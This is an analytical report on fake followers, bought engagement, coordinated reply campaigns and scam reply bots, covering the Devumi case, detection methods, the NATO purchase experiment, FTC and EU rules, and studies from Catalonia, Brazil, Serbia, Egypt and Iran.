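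Business and court records showed that Devumi had more than 200,000 customers, including athletes, actors, pastors and models. Some said they had expected real fans, while others admitted they had known or suspected the accounts were fake. An economist who had bought at least 260,000 followers told the reporters that nobody would take you seriously without "a noteworthy presence". Devumi's owner denied selling fake followers.

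The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, then brought its first case over the sale of fake signs of popularity. It alleged that Devumi had filled more than 58,000 orders for Twitter followers, over 32,000 for YouTube views and more than 4,000 for YouTube subscribers. Buyers of followers included law firm partners, investment professionals and motivational speakers who wanted to impress potential clients. Devumi also sold over 800 LinkedIn followers to companies, including banks and public relations firms.

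The FTC argued that although Devumi had not lied to those clients, giving them the means to deceive others was also a deceptive practice. The company dissolved in 2018, and the case ended in a settlement on 21 October 2019. The settlement banned Devumi and its owner from selling social media influence and imposed a $2.5 million judgment on the owner. Paul, Weiss' *Social Media Bot Company Devumi LLC Reaches $2.5 Million Settlement with FTC* (2019) calls this a $2.5 million fine, but the FTC agreed to suspend the rest once the owner had paid $250,000.

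### Followers in the order they arrived

The reporters had company records, which researchers almost never get. In *Unsupervised detection of coordinated fake-follower campaigns on social media*, Zouzou and Varol (2024) look for signs of a purchase in the list of followers. They need only the order in which the followers joined the list and the creation date of each follower's account.

They plot these facts on what they call a follower map. The horizontal axis shows the order in which the followers arrived, and the vertical axis shows when their accounts were created. Genuine followers are scattered up and down the map, because some joined the platform years ago and others last week. If a seller delivers several hundred accounts that a program registered in the same month, they form a dense patch.

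The map also gives rough dates for the follows, which Twitter did not disclose. An account cannot follow anyone before it exists, so if the 5,000th follower's account was created on 1 June 2015, all later followers must have followed on or after that date. On a popular profile, newly created accounts keep following, which moves this earliest possible date forward. If the date does not change over a thousand consecutive followers, they probably all followed within a short time.

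To find the dense patches automatically, Zouzou and Varol follow these steps:

1. Slide a window along the list of followers. For Twitter they used a window of 200 followers.
2. Divide the followers in each window into bins by creation date, and count how many fall into each bin.
3. For each bin, find the median count across all windows, and the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the counts.
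4. Score each bin in each window by how far its count exceeds the median, relative to that spread.
5. Give each follower the average score of the bins it appears in, with more weight for windows in which it is near the middle.

The score in step 4 is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{H_{ij} - M_j + 1}{\text{IQR}_j + 1}$$

where $H_{ij}$ is the number of followers in bin $j$ of window $i$, and $M_j$ and $\text{IQR}_j$ are the median and interquartile range for that bin.

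Suppose that a politician's followers usually include few accounts from 2013, but one window of 200 contains 120 of them.

| Year of creation | Median count | Interquartile range | Count in this window | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 60 | 9 | 30 | −2.9 |
| 2012 | 70 | 9 | 35 | −3.4 |
| 2013 | 20 | 4 | 120 | 20.2 |
| 2014 | 50 | 9 | 15 | −3.4 |

The 2013 accounts stand out clearly, but a typical window would have contained about 20 such accounts, so some of the 120 may belong to ordinary people who happened to follow the politician at the same time. Their accounts get similar scores to the fake accounts around them.

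Nobody had a list of real followers with every batch of fakes marked, so Zouzou and Varol first tested the method on simulated batches. They inserted these into the follower lists of 2,834 users of Dribbble, a network for designers where they expected few fakes. The method had an average AUC of 0.86 to 0.87, depending on window size, compared with 0.71 for the best of four general-purpose methods. They had modelled the simulated batches on the patterns the method is designed to detect, so the test is weak evidence of how well it detects fake followers delivered in other ways.

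They then applied the method to 1,318 Twitter accounts of Turkish politicians and media outlets, each with between 1,000 and 20 million followers. Two people labelled a sample of the followers by hand. Their labels matched the method's for 93% and 98% of the accounts, and they agreed with each other on 87%.

Zouzou and Varol examined the suspicious followers of two of these accounts. One group had high bot scores and had posted little, which fits accounts that exist mainly to raise a follower count. The other had low bot scores and had posted a lot, so a search based on bot scores would have missed it. At least 30% of the second group also followed 12 other accounts in the collection. They had followed each of the 13 accounts at almost the same moment as one another, on various dates between 2014 and 2016. Many of the suspicious accounts in the study were still active years after they began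 following people in batches.

The method works badly when most of an account's followers are fake. If nearly every window in the example contained 120 accounts from 2013, the median would rise to 120, the interquartile range would shrink to 0 and the score would fall from 20.2 to 1. A profile with almost no real followers could therefore look normal. A resold account could also look normal if real people had followed it gradually under its old name.

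### Followers that nobody bought

Fake followers on a politician's account do not show who ordered them. Zouzou and Varol suggest three explanations. The politician may have bought them. The accounts may have followed the politician to look like ordinary users interested in public life. Or someone may have sent them to help the politician's opponents, who could then point to the fakes. At Devumi's prices, a rival could have put 25,000 obviously fake followers on someone's profile for $225.

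An account's owner may benefit from fake followers that someone else bought. Devumi's records listed purchases by the owners' employees, agents, public relations companies and relatives. Twitter told the New York Times that it did not usually suspend suspected buyers, partly because it had trouble knowing who was responsible for a purchase.

Some odd patterns in an account's followers may arise without anyone buying followers. Zouzou and Varol cite a study of the accounts that followed US senators before the 2018 elections. Of these accounts, 47% dated from the same six months of 2017, and 41% of those had never posted. The senators are unlikely to have bought nearly half their followers. Twitter suggested well-known accounts to people who had just signed up, so many of the silent followers may have been new users who soon lost interest, or bots that accepted the suggestions.

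During the 2012 US campaign, Romney's account abruptly gained followers, and the press later reported that most of them were fake. That is good evidence that someone bought followers for the account, but identifying the buyer would require payment records. News reports about a politician's sudden gain in followers therefore need a second source.

### What researchers could buy in autumn 2025

The best evidence on the current market is an experiment by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round of a series that began in 2019. Between September and November 2025, the team opened 28 accounts on seven platforms and published 126 non-political posts. It then bought followers, likes, comments, shares and views from ten sellers.

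The team identified 30,011 fake accounts that had delivered more than 100,000 units of engagement, including followers. It tracked the engagement for four weeks and checked the accounts five weeks after the purchase.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still there |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
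| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The centre gives two figures for TikTok, 83.13% in its text and 68.13% in its table, and nothing else in its write-up shows which is right.

Removing a fake account does not necessarily remove its engagement. The Russian network VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement. TikTok removed between a sixth and a third of the engagement while leaving almost all the accounts. A customer who cares only about the numbers on a post would have lost less on VKontakte than on X, although VKontakte removed more accounts.

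The centre reports that platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts on average, up from 13% in 2024 and the highest rate in the series. This is the unweighted average of the seven percentages in the table, so it can differ from the share of all 30,011 accounts that were removed. If 10,000 of the accounts had been on TikTok and the rest spread evenly over the other platforms, only about 40% of the total would have been removed. The rise since 2024 is still too large to dismiss, and adding Bluesky to the experiment does not explain it, since the average for the other six platforms is 49.7%.

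Sellers also delivered more slowly, completing about 76.5% of the orders within 72 hours, compared with 96% a year earlier. The team interprets this as a sign of better defences, but sellers might also deliver slowly to avoid notice. In that case, platforms would have forced a change of tactics without necessarily stopping the sales.

Reporting fake accounts got few of them removed. After five weeks, the team reported a sample to each platform. Five days later, no platform had removed more than a quarter of its sample, and X and VKontakte had removed only 2.5% and 2%. Those two had already removed most of the fake accounts on their own, so the remaining ones may have been the hardest for their systems to detect. When the team showed TikTok some of the manipulated posts, TikTok removed the fake activity from those but not from the others.

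### How much it cost

The cost of the experiment is uncertain because the centre gives €252 for both the main purchase of engagement on all seven platforms and a separate test with paid advertisements. The figure probably belongs to the advertising test, in which the team spent €130 on advertisements and €121 on fake comments beneath them, a total of €251. The comment totals may also overlap, as the centre reports 17,553 for the main purchase and 17,442 for the advertisements.

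For €10, the team could have bought about 156,000 fake views on X. But a standard basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers cost the most on X and the least on Bluesky. A ready-made account cost about one euro cent on Instagram or X and 72 cents on VKontakte.

In the advertising test, the platforms themselves showed the posts to people. The team bought ready-to-use advertising accounts for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and set up a purchased account by hand on X. The advertisements drew 206,234 views but only 200 likes. On Instagram, sellers delivered more than three times as many fake comments as the team had ordered. They delivered about a quarter of the order on X, about a fifth on YouTube, less than 1% on Facebook and none on TikTok. TikTok was thus the most resistant to fake comments in this test, although it had removed the fewest accounts in the main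 experiment.

The team paid the ten sellers a total of about $230 in cryptocurrency. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace the payments but could follow only four of them to a seller. The others went into payment services' pooled funds and could not be traced further. One of the four sellers, probably based in Russia, had received about $265,000 in 681 payments over roughly two years. Another had received about $124,000 in 1,307 payments. Both may have earned much more through addresses that the investigators could not link to them.

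The centre found that the accounts were otherwise used mostly to promote cryptocurrency scams and advertising. But hundreds of the Facebook accounts followed pages that presented themselves as Chinese news sources, and some of the X accounts reposted criticism of the EU's Digital Services Act. This does not show that China or anyone else paid for the activity. Sellers may have their accounts follow news pages simply so that the accounts look normal.

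### Phone numbers and second-hand accounts

Platforms often require a new user to enter a code sent to a phone. A seller who wants 10,000 accounts therefore needs to receive thousands of codes, and an industry rents out phone numbers for this purpose. The University of Cambridge's Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the prices, with data from more than 500 services.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues used the index to compare the lowest price of verifying an account in 2024 and 2025. The price rose for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, fell for X and VKontakte, and stayed the same for TikTok. YouTube accounts were the most expensive to verify.

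Such prices can roughly indicate how hard a platform makes it to register fake accounts. A higher price may reflect stricter checks or higher demand. Phone verification is only part of the cost. VKontakte had the largest rise in the price of finished accounts even though verifying one had become cheaper. One reason may be that it requires registration through a mobile app, a step the researchers could not automate.

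Buyers can avoid registration by taking over an existing account. In the centre's test, accounts ready to run advertisements cost more than ordinary ones, and the price gap was widest on YouTube.

Another reason to buy a YouTube channel is that it keeps its subscribers when it is renamed. Someone could buy a cooking channel with 100,000 subscribers and turn it into a channel about cryptocurrency. Most of those subscribers would be real people, but they would have chosen to follow a cooking channel. The new owner would get a misleading subscriber count and a real chance that some subscribers would watch the next video. Removing fake accounts would not correct the count, because most of the accounts are genuine. The platform would have to tell viewers that the channel had been sold, or at least renamed.

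### What the law forbids

The FTC pursued Devumi under a general ban on deceptive practices, but in 2024 it adopted a rule specifically on fake followers. The rule, *Misuse of fake indicators of social media influence* (2024) in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids buying fake signs of influence that materially misrepresent the buyer's importance for a commercial purpose, and selling fake signs that customers could use that way. Both bans apply only to people who knew or should have known that the signs were fake. BCLP's *What the FTC's final rule means for fake indicators* (2024) lists followers, subscribers, views, likes, reposts and comments among the signs covered.

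The ban applies to buyers only if they have a "commercial purpose". It doesn't cover someone who buys followers to impress friends, and it may not cover a politician who buys them to impress voters. Sellers are more likely to be covered, because a business could use the same followers to mislead its clients.

The rule took effect on 21 October 2024. According to the FTC, courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations, but private individuals cannot sue under the rule. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* gives the maximum as $53,088 per violation, and Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) still reported that amount in October 2026. If a court had counted each of Devumi's 58,000 follower orders as a violation, the theoretical maximum penalty would have been over $3 billion.

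Enforcement has been modest, and the known cases have mainly concerned reviews, which the same rule covers. The FTC took its first public step on 22 December 2025, when it announced warning letters to ten companies (Kelley Drye, *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule*). The template for the letters lists fake followers and views among several forbidden practices. On 11 May 2026, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it had created thousands of listings for purported repair companies and invented five-star reviews (Rothermel, Gordon and Ulle, 2026, *FTC and State AGs Target Reviews and Deceptive Business Listings*). The Devumi case, which predates the rule, remains the clearest American precedent on followers.

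European Union law also treats fake popularity as a consumer problem. A 2019 amendment to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from promoting products with false reviews or misleading endorsements, including fake likes on social media. Like the American rule, it is aimed at commerce, so it is poorly suited to policing a politician's follower count.

The Digital Services Act instead requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce certain risks that their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and to consider how fake or automated accounts contribute to them. The act does not set the share of fake accounts that a platform must remove. In the centre's experiment, platforms subject to the act removed between 4% and 82% of the accounts.

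EU sanctions may restrict how some sellers are paid. Since 24 October 2025, the EU has banned companies under its jurisdiction from providing cryptocurrency services to people living in Russia or firms established there. The seller in the experiment who was probably Russian appeared to receive its money through a large exchange. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues could not tell whether this broke the sanctions, because they could not establish which of the exchange's companies held the account or who the seller really was.

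## Inflammatory content and floods of replies

An account with thousands of fake followers may look important, but hardly anyone reads its posts. It can reach a popular user's real audience by replying to that user, because the reply appears under the original post. The popular user usually gets a notification too.

Operators can use replies to harass a journalist or to make a president look loved or a proposal look unpopular. Politicians sometimes post to find out what the public thinks, and journalists may quote replies as public opinion. A flood of replies can mislead both, as Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*.

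Replies are also scarcer than likes, so an operator needs fewer of them to change how a post looks. In one part of that study, the median post targeted by a campaign had 250 likes and 31 replies. Twenty more replies would make up about 40% of the discussion on such a post, while twenty more likes would hardly be noticeable.

The tactic may sometimes backfire. X's ranking software gives more weight to posts that it predicts a viewer will reply to, so a furious argument under an opponent's post might help that post reach more people.

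### Bots and the Catalan referendum

The best-known study of bots and inflammatory content, *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico, 2018), is about Catalonia's independence referendum of 1 October 2017. Its dataset consists of Twitter posts from 22 September to 3 October that contained general search terms such as #Catalunya and #referendum. The dataset has nearly 4 million posts by almost 1 million users according to the abstract, but about 3.6 million posts by 523,000 users according to the methods section.

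Stella and colleagues classified the accounts with software that used ten features of each profile, and it labelled nearly a third of the users as bots. These bots published 23.6% of all posts but 38.8% of the replies, so the researchers inferred that bots favoured replies.

It would be easy to conclude that the bots spent most of their time writing angry replies to people, but the study's other figures contradict this. Of the contacts that bots made with humans, 74% were reposts and 25% were mentions, which leaves about 1% for replies. Bots could write a large share of the replies and still reply rarely, because there were few replies overall. If a collection of 10,000 posts included only 100 replies, bots with the same shares would have published 2,360 posts, of which 39 were replies. (A reply on Twitter normally also mentioned the person it answered, so some replies may be among the mentions.)

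Stella and colleagues kept only the stronger links, where one user had reposted another and had also replied to or mentioned them. This left about 12,000 users, whom the researchers divided into two groups with as few links between them as possible. The hashtags showed that one group supported independence and the other did not. Bots made up 18% of the pro-independence group and 12% of the other.

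The bots were at the edge of this network. Stella and colleagues measured each account's importance with PageRank, which estimates how often someone following links at random would reach an account. On average, people scored 1.8 times as high as bots.

The bots were at the edge of the network and mostly contacted well-connected people. People who received more attention from other people also tended to receive more from bots (rank correlation, Kendall's tau = 0.62). Ignoring ties, this means that in about 81% of random pairs, the person who received more attention from people also received more from bots.

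Stella and colleagues describe this as strategic targeting. When they shuffled the links at random but kept each account's number of connections, the correlation disappeared, so the number of connections alone does not explain it. But the test doesn't show that anyone chose the targets. A simple program that reposts whatever is popular would also contact well-connected people. Humans also interacted mainly with the best-connected bots, with a correlation of 0.75, and this would not be taken as evidence that they were strategically targeting bots.

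### What the bots passed on

Stella and colleagues used software to rate how positive or negative each post was. Before the vote, the average interaction between people was positive. It turned negative on 1 October, when violence broke out. Contacts from bots to people followed the same pattern, while contacts between bots showed no clear trend. Interactions among independence supporters were negative on average, and so were the bots' contacts with them. In the other group, both averages were positive.

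The researchers concluded that the bots promoted content written by people. They also read 2,413 posts by hand and found that the bots had mainly passed on news headlines from prominent accounts. Much of the "inflammatory" content was therefore news from a violent day. A headline about police injuring voters gets a negative score, as an insult does.

Sharing such headlines could still make people angrier or more afraid. However, the study counted interactions, not views, so despite its title it did not measure how much negative content people saw. It also cannot show how much of the same news they would have seen without the bots.

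Stella and colleagues go further and say that the bots' negative messages show an intent to increase conflict. Their evidence is that, among supporters of independence, hashtags about freedom appeared alongside others about fighting, dictatorship and police violence. They write in the main text that these negative associations came "exclusively from bots", but according to a figure caption, people contributed to all of them except those around one hashtag, which means "they are beasts". That hashtag is weak evidence of intent, since an angry supporter could have used it just as easily as an operator. The study did not identify any operator whose intentions could be examined.

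### Were a third of the users really bots?

Some of the accounts labelled as bots probably belonged to people. In tests, the software recognised 99% of bots but only 88% of people, so it mistook 12% of people for bots. If it made errors at the same rates in the Catalan data and labelled 33% of users as bots, then the true share $p$ follows from

$$0.33 = 0.99p + 0.12(1-p)$$

and is about 24%. More than a quarter of the supposed bots would be people. But if the software mistook 30% of the people in this discussion for bots, only about 4% of the users were bots. Stella and colleagues checked random samples of the labels by hand, which should have revealed an error that large.

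The supposed bots also posted surprisingly little. If they made up a third of the users but published only 23.6% of the posts, each posted on average over a third less than the average person. In the study by Shao and colleagues, likely bots posted about seven times as much as other accounts. Many of the Catalan "bots" may have been ordinary people with new or little-used accounts, which could explain the difference.

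### Replies after an election in Brazil

*Echoes of Automation* (Bal and Pacheco, 2025) found a much stronger shift towards replies in more than 315 million posts about Brazilian politics from August 2018 to June 2022. Among accounts that scored at least 0.9 on a simplified version of Botometer, the share of posts that were replies rose from about 25% to nearly 80% after the presidential election of October 2018. Among people, it stayed between 20% and 40%.

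Bal and Pacheco suggest that operators deployed bots to enter conversations and perhaps disrupt them. But the share of replies can rise even if their number does not. Suppose a group of bots publishes 75 reposts and 25 replies a day during a campaign. If it cuts its reposts to 6 a day after the vote, the same 25 replies make up 81% of its posts. Few accounts probably score as high as 0.9, so a handful of busy ones could also have caused much of the change.

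When the researchers set the threshold at 0.5 or 0.7, the average emotional tone of bots' posts was flatter than that of people's posts. At 0.9, it swung more sharply. A flat average can hide some very angry posts among many neutral ones, so the study neither confirms nor rules out that some bots set out to provoke people.

People write plenty of hostile replies without help from bots. *F*** You Biden* (2026), a study of X during the 2024 US election, takes its title from the most common phrase in highly toxic replies. Republicans' posts used more toxic language, but Democrats' posts received more toxic replies, mainly because of hostility from users on the other side. An angry reply is therefore poor evidence of a bot or an organised campaign.

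### 96,041 posts with coordinated replies

Organised replies are easier to study when someone has already linked the accounts to a campaign. Pote and colleagues used 43 sets of suspended accounts that Twitter had added to its archive of state-linked influence operations between October 2018 and December 2021. Earlier reports, including Serrato and Schafer's *Reply All* (2020), which examined supporters of the Chinese Communist Party, had described coordinated replying in individual networks, but Pote and colleagues were the first to measure it across many campaigns.

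The suspended accounts wrote 17.9 million replies to 15.3 million posts by outsiders, an average of about 1.2 per post. The researchers counted a post as the target of a coordinated attack if it received at least five direct replies from these accounts. Only 96,041 posts, or 0.6%, met that threshold, and they came from 15,016 users.

The threshold of five was arbitrary. It counts replies, not accounts, so two accounts that kept replying to the same post could reach it. Five accounts from the same operation might also have replied to a president's speech without anyone directing them to that post.

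The targets were mostly prominent, with a median of 22,540 followers. The median target had one targeted post. The median targeted post received eight coordinated replies, although 54 posts received more than 1,000. Eight replies could easily dominate the discussion under a post with a dozen replies, but would be a small part of it under a post with hundreds. Half of the coordinated replies arrived within about three hours.

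These figures come from the 34,185 posts that were still public when the team collected its data. Twitter had suspended about a third of the original targets, and another quarter had disappeared, perhaps deleted by their owners. Some of the suspended targets may have been spam accounts or part of campaigns that the archive did not cover, so the remaining accounts may be more respectable than the targets as a whole.

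These data do not show whether software or people wrote the replies. Twitter included the accounts in its archive because it believed that one organisation directed each set. That organisation could have used bots, paid people to type, or done both, and a median delay of three hours is compatible with all three.

### Cheering and jeering in Serbia and Egypt

Pote and colleagues used the word "attack" for supportive replies as well as harassment. According to Bush's *Fighting Like a Lion for Serbia* (2020), the accounts in the Serbian campaign did both, cheering for President Aleksandar Vučić and his party and attacking his opponents. On 26 March 2020, Twitter announced that it had removed this network of about 8,500 accounts, which had published more than 43 million posts.

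The Serbian network had 1,175 targets, more than any other in the study. About 648 were in Serbia, and most of the others were elsewhere in the Balkans. The team looked up the targets' occupations and found 102 journalists, 99 state officials, 76 news organisations and 43 politicians. The targeted posts were often about President Vučić, the 2017 election, street protests or the dispute with Kosovo. Friendly replies under posts by Vučić and his allies made him look popular, while mocking and hostile replies under opponents' posts made the opposition look disliked.

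The Egyptian campaign mostly targeted people outside Egypt. Of its 372 targets, 74 were in Saudi Arabia, 39 in Egypt, 36 in the United Arab Emirates, 30 in Qatar and 26 in Yemen. The main targets were news organisations (67), journalists (52) and state officials (29). The targeted posts were about subjects such as the Iran nuclear deal, the Houthi movement in Yemen and the military coup in Sudan.

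Pote and colleagues say that this spread of countries suggests "a potential interstate attack". But an earlier report they cite describes the operation as supporting the Saudi government and criticising those of Qatar, Turkey and Iran. Many replies to Saudi accounts may therefore have been friendly, and a count of targets by country does not show which countries the campaign was attacking.

The team categorised the targets of only these two campaigns because looking up each one by hand took a long time. The pattern in the other 41 sets could be different.

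### Finding the targeted posts

Pote and colleagues built two classifiers, one to identify posts that received coordinated replies and one to identify the accounts that wrote those replies.

To train the first, they compared 3,866 targeted posts with the same number of ordinary posts by the same 1,507 users, so that the software would not simply learn that campaigns often target journalists. The targeted posts had more replies (a median of 31, against 22) but fewer likes (250, against 420).

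The software used 99 features of each post and its replies, including how many likes, reposts and replies the post had, how soon the replies arrived and how alike they were. The most useful features were the numbers of likes, reposts and further replies that the replies received. Replies from the suspended accounts averaged 1.28 likes and 0.63 reposts, compared with 0.81 and 0.31 for other replies. The difference may come partly from the Serbian accounts, which supplied most of the examples and often boosted one another.

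The classifier had an AUC of 0.88. At the threshold the team chose, it caught 87% of the targeted posts, and 73% of its flags were correct. Half of the posts in this test were targets, so it must also have flagged about 32% of the ordinary posts. At the same threshold, if only 100 of 10,000 posts were targets, it would flag about 87 targets and 3,200 ordinary posts, so fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct.

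The ordinary posts are also an imperfect comparison because the team chose posts made after the last coordinated reply each user received, so they were always newer than the targeted ones. If a user had gained followers in the meantime, the newer posts would have had more likes for reasons unrelated to any attack.

The classifier did poorly on campaigns it had not seen. The team divided the data into six groups, trained the classifier on one group at a time and tested it on each of the others. They reported the results as F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of targets found. Where half of the posts are targets, flagging every post gives an F1 of 0.67. The classifier scored below that in 27 of the 30 tests. Pote and colleagues write that the models "can generalize", but at these thresholds the models mostly seem not to.

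### Finding the accounts behind the replies

The second classifier analyzed the accounts that had replied to targeted posts, which included 7,670 from the suspended networks and 874,248 others. The network accounts had a median age of about four and a half months, compared with two years for the others. They had posted less but had more followers.

The most useful clue was how closely an account's replies resembled other accounts' replies to the same post. This makes sense because an operator who wants to create an impression of agreement must have several accounts make the same point. Operators can vary the wording, which language models now make easier, but if they vary the message too much, the accounts no longer appear to agree.

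The team first tested this classifier on equal numbers of network and non-network accounts, and then on the real proportions, where fewer than 1% of accounts belonged to a network.

| | Equal numbers | Real proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that were correct | 93% | 70% |
| Share of network accounts found | 92% | 72% |
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The AUC hardly changes, but in the more realistic test, three in ten flagged accounts did not belong to the networks. That is still a good result given how rare the networks' accounts are. The result depends on somebody having already found the targeted posts, which is the harder part.

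This classifier also worked better on unfamiliar campaigns. It scored below 0.67 in only five of 30 tests, and in four of those it had been trained only on the Serbian accounts. Many campaigns seem to post similar replies, but the engagement those replies receive varies more between campaigns.

Both classifiers might flag activists who organise a protest in the replies to a minister's post. Pote and colleagues therefore recommend that people check the results before accusing anyone. The team could not test the classifiers on current posts because X had restricted access to its data.

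### Bots that wait for a word

Some reply bots watch for a trigger word and reply to whoever uses it. Akhtar, Masood and colleagues (2026), in *TBTrackerX*, set up an account on X to attract these bots. From 1 to 30 March 2024, the account published short posts such as "I need help with" followed by one of ten trigger words. The researchers collected the replies 12 hours after each post and did not respond to any.

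They received 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts.

| What the accounts offered | Trigger words | Accounts | Replies | Suspended by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake technical support | Two cryptocurrency wallets, "hacked" | 1,201 | 2,019 | 67% |
| Illicit goods | "IPTV", "shrooms" | 724 | 1,072 | 57% |
| False gifts or romance | A payment app, "sugar daddy" | 504 | 977 | 65% |
| Services judged harmless | "logo", "graphic designer", "essay" | 247 | 384 | 13% |

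The accounts in the table add up to slightly more than 2,647, probably because some replied to more than one kind of word. About 91% of the replies came from the three malicious groups, but seven of the ten words were included to attract such accounts, so the figure is weak evidence of what share of all trigger bots are scams.

Someone who posts that they cannot open their cryptocurrency wallet may receive a reply within hours, apparently from another user, recommending a customer support email address that belongs to a scammer. The fake support accounts gave an email address in 1,225 replies. Sellers of illicit goods usually named another account to contact, and accounts offering gifts asked for a private message. Moving the conversation elsewhere means X sees less of the fraud itself.

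The best evidence of coordination was that different accounts gave out the same contact details. Twenty contacts were each promoted by at least ten fake support accounts, while no two accounts offering harmless services shared a contact. About half of the fake support replies also had an email address in brackets in the middle of a sentence, which suggests that a program inserted it into a template.

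The replies often made the same point in different words, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as paraphrasing to avoid X's filters. Their software scored most pairs of replies above 0.9 for similarity in meaning, although the pairs shared few words. But the harmless accounts scored about as high, so these scores alone do not show deliberate evasion, and the templates are stronger evidence of it.

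The groups also timed their replies differently. More than three quarters of the accounts offering gifts or romance had posted at least five replies in a row with no more than 15 seconds between them. More than 80% of the fake support accounts left gaps of five minutes or more between replies, so a rule against rapid posting would have missed many of them.

Three reviewers judged that 96% of the accounts that remained active were bots. This judgment is convincing for the accounts with shared templates and contacts, but less so for the harmless ones. The researchers describe many of those as real freelancers, one of whom asked why the bait post contained a string of numbers (a timestamp the team added to make each post unique). A designer who regularly searches X for people who need a logo could look much like a trigger bot.

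By December 2024, X had suspended 57% to 67% of the malicious accounts, depending on the group, and 640 remained. Most of the remaining accounts had stopped posting by August, so operators may have abandoned them. Many of the fake support accounts had also lost followers. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that operators cut these connections to avoid detection, but X may instead have removed the fake followers.

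The team also trained a classifier to separate malicious accounts from harmless ones. It had an F1 score of 0.88 on types of scam that were in its training data. When the team trained it only on gift and romance scams and tested it on fake support accounts, the score fell to 0.38. Adding 1% of the fake support accounts to the training data raised the score to 0.84. A platform could therefore adapt quickly to a new scam, but someone would first have to notice it and label some examples.

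The experiment used one account for one month, so it missed bots that respond to other words. It also did not measure how many people lost money. The malicious and harmless accounts together had recently replied to more than 84,000 other users, but most of those users may have ignored the replies. Akhtar and colleagues cite earlier research that traced at least 38.4 bitcoin stolen through fake support scams of this kind.

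Automated replies were still common enough in 2026 for X to act against them again. In July it removed 42,000 chatbot accounts, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026).

### People who do the same work in Iran

Governments can also flood a discussion with hostile posts from real supporters. In *It is not all automated and false*, Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues (2026) studied Persian-language Twitter during the protests that followed the September 2022 death of Mahsa Amini, whom Iran's morality police had arrested over the country's dress code.

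The researchers collected posts from the first two months that had received more than 1,000 likes in a day. They identified 1,388 pro-government accounts in this collection and read all 6,170 of the collected posts from those accounts. They judged that about 84% of the accounts were probably not part of a coordinated inauthentic campaign. Only 4% were fake. They could identify the owners of about 45% of the accounts, while another 42% remained anonymous.

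Incivility was the most common tactic, appearing in almost 40% of the posts. Government supporters called protesters prostitutes and compared them to the Islamic State. Some replaced "life" in the slogan "Woman, Life, Liberty" with a similar Persian word for debauchery. Another 23% of posts praised the government or its military strength, or described everyday life as if nothing was happening. False information and conspiracy theories each appeared in about 8%.

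More than half of the posts with an identifiable aim were meant to change the subject, for example to violence by protesters or problems in Western countries. Kermani and colleagues argue that insults helped with this by drawing protesters into disputes that used up their time and energy. They did not measure whether these tactics worked.

The posts may still have been organised. Many supporters published religious blessings or praise for Iran's leader, each in their own words. Kermani and colleagues call this "idea astroturfing" and suspect that organisers gave people a theme to write about. Government employees might write such posts in return for promotion, though the researchers offer no direct evidence that anyone gave such instructions. Supporters of a government can also take up the same theme because they have seen others do it.

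Smaller accounts sometimes copied a popular post word for word. These copies received little attention, so most would have fallen below the threshold of 1,000 likes. It would also have excluded nearly all replies and unpopular bot posts, which other studies count. Kermani and colleagues say their results contradict earlier findings of heavy bot activity, but they looked only at the most successful posts. Bots could have been numerous among less popular posts, or could have supplied some of the likes that made the top posts successful.

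## Networks of accounts that boost one another

An operator's accounts can like and repost one another's posts to make them look successful, so the operator does not have to buy that engagement. The accounts can also follow one another. These mutual-boosting networks may consist of bots, hijacked accounts or real people trading favours, and some of the best-documented examples contain few bots.

### 99,000 reposts without a reader

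Suppose an operator runs 100 accounts, each of which writes 10 posts and reposts everything the other 99 write. The group then has 1,000 posts with 99 reposts each, or 99,000 reposts, before anyone outside it has read a post. If all the accounts also follow one another, each has 99 followers. Doubling the group to 200 accounts would roughly quadruple the total, to 398,000 reposts.

These numbers are useless until someone outside the network sees them. Only other members follow these accounts, so even the extra weight that X's August 2026 code gave to mutual follows would just move posts up in feeds that nobody reads. The operator still needs another way to get a post to real users, such as search results, a mention, a reply or a few genuine followers.

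### Density, reciprocity and clustering

Researchers describe such groups with measures from network science. Draw a link from account A to account B if A has reposted B at least once. Density is the share of possible links that exist. With $n$ accounts and $m$ links,

$$D = \frac{m}{n(n-1)}$$

Reciprocity is the share of links that the other account returns. If $m_r$ of the links are returned,

$$R = \frac{m_r}{m}$$

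Clustering measures how often an account's contacts also have links with one another. If account $i$ has links with $k_i$ others, and $t_i$ pairs of those others have a link between them, then

$$C_i = \frac{2t_i}{k_i(k_i-1)}$$

In the closed group, each of the 100 accounts links to the other 99, so $m$ is 9,900 and the density is 1. Every link is returned, so reciprocity is 1. Each account's 99 contacts form 4,851 pairs, all linked, so clustering is also 1.

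For comparison, in another invented group, 100 amateur astronomers each repost five of the others, and 150 of these links are returned. One member has links with eight people. Those eight form 28 pairs, and four of the pairs are linked.

| | Closed group | Astronomers |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 9,900 | 500 |
| Density | 1 | 0.05 |
| Reciprocity | 1 | 0.30 |
| Clustering of one member | 1 | 0.14 |

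Ordinary communities are sparsely connected because people have limited time and particular tastes. Their connections are also lopsided, since thousands of people may repost a famous astronomer who reposts none of them. Density falls as a community grows, because someone who follows 200 members follows 20% of a community of 1,000 but only 0.2% of one with 100,000.

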